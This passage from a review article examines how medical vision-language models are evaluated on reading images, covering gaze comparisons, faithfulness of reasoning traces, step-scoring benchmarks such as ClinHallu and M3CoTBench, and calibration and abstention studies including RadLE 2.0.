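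Eye tracking is another way to compare models with radiologists. According to *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), datasets such as EGD and REFLACX record radiologists' eye movements and what they say as they read each X-ray. Researchers can then match a spoken finding to the place the radiologist was looking at. In *Eyes on the Image* (2025), Riju, Joy and Anwar write that medical vision-language models still struggle to match radiologists' attention. They used gaze recordings to train a chest X-ray model.

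*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) directly compares the attention maps of radiologists with those of GazeX, another chest X-ray model trained on radiologists' gaze. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps distribute attention in the same proportions. Pairs of radiologists averaged more than 0.90, and GazeX reached 0.89 with two of the radiologists.

These high scores are weak evidence that GazeX learned about individual patients. The radiologists all spent most of their time on the centre of the chest, so a map that highlighted the centre of every X-ray might also score well. Comparing GazeX with such a map would show how much it had learned about each patient. The result is also weak evidence about general-purpose models, which have not been trained to imitate gaze.

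Outside researchers have no attention maps for GPT, Gemini or Claude. But some models can now enlarge parts of an image before answering, and o3's trace on the hernia case contains repeated references to zooming in. If the software recorded which regions a model enlarged, researchers could compare those regions with where radiologists looked.

### Whether the reasoning determines the answer

Reasoning traces are useful only if they reflect what determined the model's answer, a property called faithfulness. Zafar and colleagues found that small models often described visual details but gave the same answer when the image was swapped, which is a reason to doubt that their traces are faithful. In RadLE, the ChatGPT and Gemini websites showed only summaries of the models' reasoning, so a contradiction or missing step could come from the summary.

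In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness by editing the models' reasoning. They gave two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, about 500 closed questions each from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, for example from "present" to "absent" or from "left" to "right". The medical model then continued from the edited text and gave an answer. The researchers counted only cases in which the edit should have changed the answer.

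LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of these cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its clinical meaning changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. The written reasoning therefore influenced many of the answers, but not all of them.

The effect depended on which detail was edited. When the edit reversed whether a finding was present, the answer changed to match in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. When the edit switched left and right, the answer changed to match in only 17.2% and 47.4% of cases, though these figures come from 29 and 38 questions, respectively. Even if such a model's reasoning gives the correct side, then, a clinician cannot assume that the answer depends on that statement.

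The method of delivering the edit also mattered. When the researchers presented the edited text to LLaVA-Med as outside evidence, its answers followed the edit in only 33.3% of cases. Neither method shows why the model wrote the original reasoning. The explanations were also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and some nearly stated the answer. A model that has just written that the heart looks enlarged can be expected to answer "yes" when asked about enlargement. The results may not apply to the much longer traces of models such as GPT-5.

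A clinician can check a reasoning trace against the image and find false statements even if the trace does not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. But the clinician cannot safely assume that the first error in the trace caused the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 might have described kidney cysts and then inferred polycystic kidney disease, or it might have favoured that diagnosis from the start and described cysts to match.

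### Human bias terms for models

Clinicians recognise the patterns that terms such as "anchoring" describe. These terms can also suggest safeguards, such as asking a model for evidence against its first diagnosis. Jing and colleagues also use "anchoring", writing that models often kept their first diagnosis when new information contradicted it, while medical students were better at correcting themselves.

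Their scores support this only indirectly. In multi-step cases, the students averaged 6.0%, and ten of the 16 models scored higher, including GPT-5 at 19.5%. The students did better on these cases than on the other tasks, where they scored 3.3%, while most models did worse. But a lower score on harder cases does not show that a model failed to revise its diagnosis. To show that, researchers would need to count how often each model changed its diagnosis when the evidence required it.

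The main objection to bias terms is that they imply a cause. "Availability bias" suggests that GPT-5 overused pneumonia because it was common in the training data, but the model's visual features may not have distinguished pneumonia from a rare malformation. "Inattentional bias" implies limited attention, but a model that does not mention the liver may still have processed that part of the image. Datta and colleagues describe the four patterns as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

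*MedEvo* (2026) uses more neutral labels, such as "missed finding", "anatomy or laterality error" and "omitted evidence", which raters can apply without guessing at the cause. It also pairs visual errors with corrections. For example, the correction for a wrong-side error is a second check of landmarks and orientation. Under this scheme, the overlooked cirrhosis would be a missed finding. The second bone connection in the foot would be omitted evidence, because GPT-5 had identified it but left it out of the diagnosis.

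Bias terms are more useful as hypotheses that researchers can test. To test for framing, they could repeat the foot case with a prompt that allows more than one diagnosis. To test for anchoring, they could replace the first diagnosis in an open model's reasoning trace and see whether the final answer changes to match. To test for availability bias, they would need the training data, which the developers have not disclosed.

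## Tests that score each step of the reasoning

A model that calls a smoker's lung nodule a harmless scar may have misread the nodule's irregular edge as smooth. It may have identified the edge correctly but relied on the false premise that scars usually have irregular edges. Or it may have had both the finding and the medical facts right but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A score based on final answers does not distinguish these errors, although better visual features would correct the misread edge but not the false premise about scars.

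Clinicians can find where an error began by reading the model's explanation, but checking thousands of explanations by hand takes too long. Step-scoring benchmarks automate this checking. Researchers prepare a reference version of each step and ask the model to write its own reasoning. A judge, usually another language model, then compares the two and scores each step as well as the final answer.

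### ClinHallu's three stages

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues released ClinHallu, which has 7,031 questions from VQA-RAD, PathVQA, MedXpertQA and MedFrameQA, whose questions each include several images. Every ClinHallu question has a three-part reference. The first part, visual recognition, describes the image without giving a diagnosis. The second, knowledge recall, states the relevant medical facts without mentioning the image. The third, reasoning integration, combines the two to reach the answer.

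The researchers tested 11 models, most of them small and open. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, judged whether each step contained anything hallucinated, unsupported or medically incorrect. ClinHallu's definition of hallucination therefore includes false medical facts and faulty inferences, and one such statement counts against the whole step. To keep early errors from affecting later scores, the researchers gave each model the reference visual step before judging its knowledge step, and both reference steps before judging its integration step.

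The table shows averages across the four sources for five of the models.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed visual step | Flawed knowledge step | Flawed integration step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 67.2% | 47.2% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

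All 11 models went wrong most often in the visual step. MedGemma-4B's high rate in the last column partly reflects unfinished replies.

The scores also show that models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of questions correctly but had a flawed visual step in 47.8%. Even if every wrong answer (21.4% of questions) had a flawed visual step, at least 26.4% of questions had a correct answer that followed one. That is at least a third of its correct answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives at least 5.4% of questions, or about one correct answer in 15.

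### A hip injury, stage by stage

One ClinHallu question shows a pelvic X-ray of an adolescent boy hurt in a track competition and asks which of five muscles was most likely responsible. The reference visual step describes a small detached fragment of bone just below the anterior inferior iliac spine, a bump on the front of the pelvis. The knowledge step explains that growing athletes can tear off a piece of bone where a tendon attaches, and lists where each muscle attaches. The rectus femoris, a muscle at the front of the thigh, attaches to that bump, so it is the answer.

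Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint. It then stated that the gluteus medius moves the leg outwards and is prone to injury, and chose that muscle.

The researchers next replaced the model's knowledge step with the reference and kept its visual step. The model still chose the gluteus medius. It applied the reference list of attachments to a fracture that did not exist, and swapped two of the attachments. When the researchers supplied both reference steps, the model chose the rectus femoris.

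Yang and colleagues present the case as a combined failure of vision and knowledge. But their published example does not include a run with only the visual step corrected, so the model might have stated correctly where the rectus femoris attaches if it had identified the broken bone.

### Replacing one stage at a time

The researchers repeated these replacements on every question. The gain from a correct visual step is

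gain = accuracy with the reference visual step − accuracy with the model's own steps

They calculated the gains from a correct knowledge step and from both steps together in the same way. The table gives the average gains for the 11 models in percentage points.

| Corrected step | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MedFrameQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 15.5 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Knowledge | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
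| Both | 20.0 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 43.4 |

On VQA-RAD, which asks fairly simple questions about radiology images, misreading the image mattered most. On the specialist questions in MedXpertQA, missing knowledge mattered more, but the pattern also depends on the model. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct knowledge raised its MedXpertQA accuracy by 38.4 points, while giving it a correct description of the image raised it by 8.8. Gemini 3 Flash, which already scored 85.0%, gained 7.5 points from the knowledge and 8.3 from the description. A strong model seems to have learned most of the facts these questions require, so its remaining errors come as much from misreading the image as from missing knowledge.

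On MedXpertQA, substituting a correct description fixed 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The models also generated their reasoning with some randomness, so a few answers would probably have changed without any replacement.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, because models rarely made errors in the integration step. But that step was unusually easy in this test. A model that has just read that a fragment lies below a certain bump, and that the rectus femoris attaches to that bump, has little left to work out. Radiologists have the harder task of reasoning from findings that may be wrong, which ClinHallu's integration score does not measure.

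*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a second benchmark, using descriptions written by radiologists. The researchers built the benchmark, MedThinkVQA, from the Eurorad teaching cases and removed cases that text-only models could solve. Its 720 test cases have about eight images each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 55.3% and GPT-5.2 with 54.9%.

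Adding the radiologist's summary of the imaging findings raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42.0 points and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 50.5. The reported ratios imply final scores of about 88% and 82%, so the summary narrowed the gap between the two models. When the models used summaries they had written themselves, accuracy fell, by 7.0 to 9.5 points for GPT-5.

The gains from the radiologists' summaries probably overstate how much a model's ability to see the image matters. The radiologists knew the diagnosis when they wrote the summaries, and some of them reveal it. In the paper's example, the radiologist wrote that the X-ray suggested situs inversus totalis, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, which is the correct option. The researchers screened the patient histories for such leaks, but a model given this summary could answer without interpreting any findings.

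### Training on correct steps

ClinHallu's reference steps can also be used to train models. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,221 questions from VQA-RAD and 10,187 from PathVQA, and varied which parts of the reference the model learned to write.

| Training target | VQA-RAD: correct answers | VQA-RAD: flawed visual step | PathVQA: correct answers | PathVQA: flawed visual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
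| No further training | 80.4% | 32.3% | 72.7% | 34.7% |
| Answer only | 82.8% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 32.8% |
| Visual step | 82.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| Knowledge step | 81.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% | 44.8% |
| All three steps | 83.7% | 22.6% | 78.8% | 27.6% |

Training on all three steps gave the best results. It added 5.2 points of accuracy on PathVQA over training on answers alone, but only 0.9 on VQA-RAD. The fall in flawed descriptions is more interesting, because reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers can produce models whose visual claims have little to do with the image. Training on the knowledge step alone had a similar side effect on PathVQA, improving accuracy but raising flawed descriptions by 10 points.

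Part of the improvement may be imitation. The same model wrote the reference steps for training and testing, so the trained model could have learned to describe images in the style of the references the judge used. A test with references written by clinicians would show how much of the improvement comes from reading the images more accurately.

### Matching a clinician's sequence of steps

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based the reasoning steps in *M3CoTBench* on interviews with clinicians at five hospitals. Most said they first identify the type of examination, then note the key features, reach a conclusion, and finally consider matters such as cause or treatment. The benchmark has 1,079 images, each with one question, and covers 24 types of examination, from X-rays to endoscopy.

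The score compares a model's steps with those in a reference. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference steps that the model covers. If a model writes five steps about the smoker's X-ray and three of them match a four-step reference, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. The F1 score, which balances the two, is 67%.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy with steps |
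|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 70.1% | 66.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3% | 63.4% | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.2% | 48.3% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

GPT-5 had the highest precision of these four models and the lowest recall. According to Jiang and colleagues, it often gave an answer without the intermediate steps. Its low F1 score therefore reflects how much it wrote more than whether its reasoning was sound. Some of the omissions, such as not stating that an X-ray is an X-ray, would not concern a clinician.

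M3CoTBench also measures consistency, or how similar a model's sequence of steps is across questions of the same type. A model can follow a consistent sequence and still make errors in the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on consistency, at 85.2%, but its steps matched the reference less well than GPT-4.1's.

### Cases that unfold over several turns

Doctors usually receive information in stages, and part of their skill is revising a diagnosis as new evidence arrives. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, tested this ability in AI models with ClinMM-Bench, a set of 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images, each presented over an average of 5.45 turns. In one case, early scans and cell samples suggested cancer, but the lesion later shrank and a biopsy pointed to organising pneumonia,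 a form of lung inflammation. The model gave too much weight to the early evidence and diagnosed cancer.

GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases, the highest share of 15 models. To score the reasoning, the researchers had a model split it into single statements and compare them with statements from the original report. GPT-5's reasoning covered 59.9% of the reference statements. The hallucination score is the share of a model's statements that the reference does not support. This definition is also broad, because it covers unsupported laboratory results and inferences as well as findings on images.

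| Model | Radiology (679 cases) | Neurology (98 cases) | Dermatology (63 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 12.4% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.2% | 6.0% | 7.4% |

All three models' hallucination scores were at least twice as high in radiology as in neurology. Each model's confidence intervals for the two specialties do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reason could be that radiology relies more on images, but the radiology cases were also harder. Across all 15 models, diagnoses scored an average of 0.65 out of 2 in radiology and 0.95 in neurology. Harder cases could raise hallucination scores because a model that gives the wrong diagnosis will tend to write statements that the correct reasoning does not support.

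The scores are also hard to interpret because the definitions are inconsistent. The paper reports "fact density", the share of a model's statements that are valid. If every statement were either valid or unsupported, this share and the hallucination score would add up to 100%. For Gemini 3 Pro they are 41.2% and 8.5%, which leaves about half of its statements in neither group. Many of these may be true details of the case that the reference reasoning did not use. The judge must have used a narrower definition of hallucination than the stated one, so the scores are safer for comparing models than as absolute rates.

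*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) disrupted the information given to models by withholding key evidence, delaying it or adding a contradiction, such as a positive hepatitis B result in a patient whose markers were otherwise negative. A judge model then scored whether the tested model noticed missing information, asked useful questions, detected contradictions, updated its diagnosis and based its conclusion on the evidence supplied. The researchers applied every combination of disruptions to 90 cases, only 15 of which came from the benchmark's multimodal tasks.

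They conclude that performance drops most in detecting contradictions and updating the diagnosis, particularly when evidence is both missing and delayed. The multimodal results for contradictions are less clear than this conclusion suggests.

| Model | Original case | Evidence missing and delayed | Contradiction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 39% | 100% |
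| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 29% | 73% |

The largest drops came in a condition where the researchers had not added a contradiction. Those percentages must be based on whatever inconsistencies the cases already contained, and there were probably few of them. When the researchers did add a contradiction, two of the three models always found it.

Ding and colleagues also tracked unsupported claims from turn to turn, pooling text and image cases. The disruptions barely raised the rate at which models invented facts, but invented facts more often persisted into later turns and became premises for further reasoning. If this holds for image cases alone, an effusion that a model invents in its first reply could still affect its advice several messages later.

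### The effect of longer reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether models read images better when they reason for longer, and the results with images are mixed. On Med-HALT, a benchmark without images, Kim and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucination, and recent models made moderate but consistent gains.

| Test | Change in reasoning | Model | Change in accuracy (points) |
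|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE | Low to high effort | GPT-5 | +1 |
| M3CoTBench | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 4 commercial models | −0.5 to +1.3 |
| M3CoTBench | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 14 other models | −7.9 to +4.5 |
| MedThinkVQA | Thinking mode off to on | GPT-5.2 | +5.0 |
| MedThinkVQA | Thinking mode off to on | GPT-5 mini | +6.5 |
| ClinMM-Bench | Minimal to medium effort | GPT-5 | +6.6 |
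| ClinMM-Bench | Ordinary to "thinking" version | Qwen3-VL, three sizes | −1.9 to −0.2 |

The ClinMM-Bench figures count only completely correct diagnoses. RadLE has 50 cases and gives half a mark for a partly correct diagnosis, so one such diagnosis can account for a gain of one percentage point. Datta and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens per response, which could have cut long reasoning short. But GPT-5 took about a minute on average to respond at high effort, which suggests that it did reason at length.

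M3CoTBench suggests that small models which normally answer at once often do worse when made to explain themselves first. Step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy in 15 of 18 models, which seems to be the strongest evidence against longer reasoning, but the prompts may have changed little for the commercial models. GPT-5 took only 10% longer with them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% longer, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Instruct took 94 times as long. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already reason before they reply, so asking them to answer directly mostly hides the reasoning.

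Most of these results could be explained if reasoning corrects errors of knowledge and logic but not mistakes in perceiving the image. Reasoning would then improve results on text, as Kim and colleagues found, but barely improve them on RadLE, where the model has a single image and no history. This explanation also fits the gains on MedThinkVQA and ClinMM-Bench, which include histories and several images to combine.

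Reasoning could even make a misreading of the image worse. Jiang and colleagues describe a question about a blood cell in which the model's step-by-step answer focused on the shape of the nucleus and neglected the granules that define the cell type. Yao and colleagues suggest that weak models such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, which sometimes did much worse with reasoning than without it, mostly elaborate on what they have misread. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly. The drop in accuracy when models relied on their own summaries is consistent with it.

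Other results fit this pattern less well. ClinMM-Bench cases contain plenty of text, yet the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL did slightly worse than the ordinary ones and had higher hallucination scores. Small models may lack the knowledge that reasoning would draw on. The thinking versions were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. On MedThinkVQA, the benefit of thinking for GPT-5 grew as the researchers revealed more of the images, reaching 8.1 points. Reasoning therefore helped the model use visual evidence, perhaps by combining findings that it had read correctly from individual images.

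A direct test would run the same cases at different levels of reasoning effort, with and without a correct description of the images. If the explanation is right, extra effort should help more when the model has a correct description. The explanation should not hold for models that can enlarge part of an image while they reason, because their extra reasoning can include another look at the image.

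### Model judges and their references

Step scores depend on the accuracy of the judge that assigns them. In ClinHallu, two members of the research group with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the benchmark. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.83 on visual steps, 0.79 on knowledge and 0.81 on integration, only slightly below their agreement with each other. On MedThinkVQA, two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases. Their agreement with the GPT-5 judge ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. The experts found errors in 44 steps and attributed 77% of those errors to misreading the image.

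Automatic scores and human ratings agreed much less in MedBench v5, with a kappa of 0.32 on 440 open-ended answers, although the human raters were fairly consistent with one another. Grading a free answer on a five-point scale is harder than deciding whether a step contains an error. The comparison did not cover the scores for detecting contradictions and updating diagnoses, so their reliability is unknown.

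Some models judged their own output. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the diagnoses on ClinMM-Bench and were also among the models tested. On M3CoTBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped draft the reference steps, served as one of the judges and had the highest F1 score. That ranking may be accurate, but a model that helps write the reference steps is likely to produce steps that resemble them.

A single reference can also penalise sound reasoning. One radiologist might suspect cancer in the smoker's nodule because of its irregular edge, and another because it has grown since an earlier film. If the reference mentions only the edge, the second radiologist loses marks for recall. M3CoTBench allows several valid routes and scores the model's answer against the one it matches best. Its fixed order of steps is a simplification, because some of the clinicians interviewed said they start with an intuitive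 diagnosis and then check the features.

The weakest part of ClinHallu is its reference reasoning. Qwen3.5-Plus, another Alibaba model, wrote the reference steps from the image and the question. The researchers then kept every reference that had the right format and supported the correct answer. A reference that reached the right answer through an invented finding could pass this filter, even though the benchmark is meant to detect that kind of error. The human check covered the judge's labels for the tested models' steps, not whether the references matched the images.

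The filter also excludes questions that Qwen3.5-Plus could not answer. This may be why Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.0% on ClinHallu's MedXpertQA questions, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% on the full set in the MIRAGE study. Models may fail on the excluded questions for different reasons. M3CoTBench's references were prepared more carefully. Models drafted them, but a medically trained student and then specialists corrected the drafts.

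## Confidence, abstention and repeated answers

Suppose a model reads the smoker's X-ray and reports, without hedging, that the lung nodule is a harmless scar. If the nodule is in fact cancer, a patient or doctor who trusts the report may do nothing more, and the tumour keeps growing. If the model had written that it could not tell a scar from a cancer, the obvious next step would have been a CT scan or a radiologist's opinion, either of which could have found the cancer.

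A model's confidence helps a clinician only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It also helps if the model abstains when it is likely to be wrong, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Accuracy scores measure neither of these and often penalise abstention.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare most benchmarks to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On a 100-question exam with five options per question, a model that can work out 60 answers and replies "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60%. A model that can work out the same 60 but guesses the rest gets about eight more right and scores about 68%, with no penalty for its roughly 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue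 that developers who optimise models for such tests may be training them to guess.

Some of the medical tests in earlier sections are flawed because they count refusals to answer as errors. This is why, for example, GPT-4o scored far below GPT-5 on the journal quizzes without their images.

The argument also covers an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that cannot tell them apart will write some false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after this stage should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. Their proofs do not deal specifically with medical images, but by analogy, a model whose visual features do not separate pneumonia from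 a healthy lung will make false statements about pneumonia whenever it has to give a definite answer. It could still reply that it is unsure, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, makes the general point that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

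The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, but the size of the deduction matters. If a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one costs *b* and the chance of being right is *p*, then answering is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. That is better than a blank only when

*p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
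|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Spanish residency exam | +3 | −1 | 25% |
| Equal reward and penalty | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| Error nine times as costly | +1 | −9 | 90% |

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested whether models could raise their scores on the Spanish exam, which deducts points for wrong answers, by abstaining. They gave four open models 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam, and estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's record on the other seven years. Abstaining never raised a score, because even the least confident tenth of a model's answers was right 29% to 47% of the time, above the 25% needed to break even. Under the Spanish rule, an answer with a 40% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the same answer would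 lose 0.6 points on average.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that the penalty is too mild to distinguish models with informative confidence from models without it. They add that errors in a clinic can be far worse than a referral, which raises the break-even point towards 100%. Only about one exam question in eight includes an image, so their results are mostly about text.

### RadLE 2.0

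In July 2026 the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released a second version of its RadLE benchmark that scores confidence as well as accuracy. It has 200 cases, and the lab compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder, the models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

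The maximum of 2,000 points implies ten points per case. The Decoder does not list the points for the lower confidence ratings, so the example below assumes that a model rates every diagnosis at full confidence.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Passed on | Accuracy over 200 cases | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Answer half the cases | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40% | 800 − 200 = 600 |

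The first strategy wins on accuracy and the second wins clearly on points.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Because wrong diagnoses lose points, the radiologists would have needed about 149 correct diagnoses (75%) to reach their score if they had answered every case at full confidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5, so it must have lost more points on wrong diagnoses or given its correct ones lower confidence ratings.

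Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate handover index, which combines how reliable a model's diagnoses are when it gives them, the share of cases it handles alone and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The Decoder reports that the model's hallucination rate had recently fallen by nearly half because it was declining to answer more often. xAI's Grok 4.5, by contrast, hallucinates more than its predecessor.

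Open models and models with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab concluded that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more. Under the scoring rule, a group of full-confidence diagnoses lowers the total score if fewer than half of them are right.

Models that behave very differently can get the same total score. If it gave every diagnosis at full confidence, a model could score 760 points with 138 right and 62 wrong, or with 80 right, 4 wrong and 116 abstentions. The first model would make more than 15 times as many confident errors, while the second would leave more than half the cases to radiologists. The better choice depends on whether a radiologist is available. RadLE 2.0 deducts no points for abstaining, although in a hospital each abstention takes up a specialist's time.

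The penalty is also still mild by clinical standards. When rewards and penalties are equal, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains points on average by giving a diagnosis with full confidence. Few doctors would tell a patient that such a nodule was certainly harmless if they had a 40% chance of being wrong.

### Measures of calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and about 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

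ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers at 65% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score, is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help identify which answers to check. For example, a model that stated 50% confidence for every answer and was right half the time would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

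The two measures differed for the models that took the Spanish exam. Their average confidence was 91% to 99% but their accuracy was only 62% to 76%, which gave an ECE of 0.21 to 0.29. Their AUROC was about 0.76 to 0.80, so a hospital could still have used their confidence to decide which answers to check first. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to each option, but chatbot users usually see only a number or phrase that the model writes.

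In that study, the models' confidence did not indicate whether their reasoning was sound. On 108 questions with a physician's commentary, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason in 13% to 38% of their correct answers. They were about as confident in these answers as in correct answers with sound reasons. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the language model that graded the reasons marked some sound ones as unsound.

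Radiologists are imperfectly calibrated too. MIT researchers found that radiologists tend to be overconfident when they describe a condition as "very likely" and underconfident when they use words such as "possibly" (*New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, 2025). In an Israeli study, professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time but were highly confident, as the news site ynet reported in *80% confidence, only 37% success* (2026). A fair test of a model's calibration would therefore include human readers on the same cases, as RadLE 2.0 does.

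### Confident errors on brain MRI

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, August 2026) examined stated confidence in six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models were tested on 4,032 MRI slices from 250 people, some with treated brain tumours and some healthy, plus 70 control images of other subjects or random noise. The multiple-choice questions covered the type of MRI sequence, the viewing plane, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. The models had to choose an answer and give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

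The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of each model's errors that had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence when wrong | Errors stated at 80% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 97% | About 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 95% | About 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 92% | 98% |
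| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 84% | 73% |

A hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a radiologist would have caught almost none of the errors made by Gemma-4-12B or MedGemma-4B. Raising the cut-off would not have helped much with Gemma-4-12B, whose wrong answers averaged 97% confidence. Its right answers averaged at most about 98%, if the figures pool all the questions. This upper limit comes from the model's accuracy of 67.0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 30.7 percentage points. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence across all answers was at most 97.7%.

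The most accurate model was thus the most overconfident when wrong. This result is a reason not to assume that accurate models are well calibrated, but six models, three of them from the Gemma family, are too few to establish that better models are generally more overconfident. Gemma-4-12B also differs from the others in processing images without a separate encoder.

Some of the overconfidence was on questions the models could barely answer. All six were close to chance at identifying which side the tumour was on. A radiologist can quickly tell the side from a properly labelled slice, so a model's confident answer to this question may look more trustworthy than it is.

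Five of the six models answered every multiple-choice question, and Gemma-4-12B answered 99.6%. This is weak evidence that the models are unwilling to abstain, because they were instructed to answer. The irrelevant control images are a better test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained appropriately on 37% of them and Gemma-4-12B on 75%. When the questions were open-ended, the models reported abnormal findings on 3% to 13% of the images that did not support any. Gemma-4-12B had nearly the highest rate, at 12.7%, even though it was the most accurate model and abstained most often on irrelevant images.

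The study included no version of GPT, Gemini or Claude, and its findings may not apply to them because stated confidence partly reflects how developers train each model to express certainty. RadLE 2.0 is better evidence for the leading commercial models, several of which also gave many wrong diagnoses at high confidence.

### Attempts to correct overconfidence

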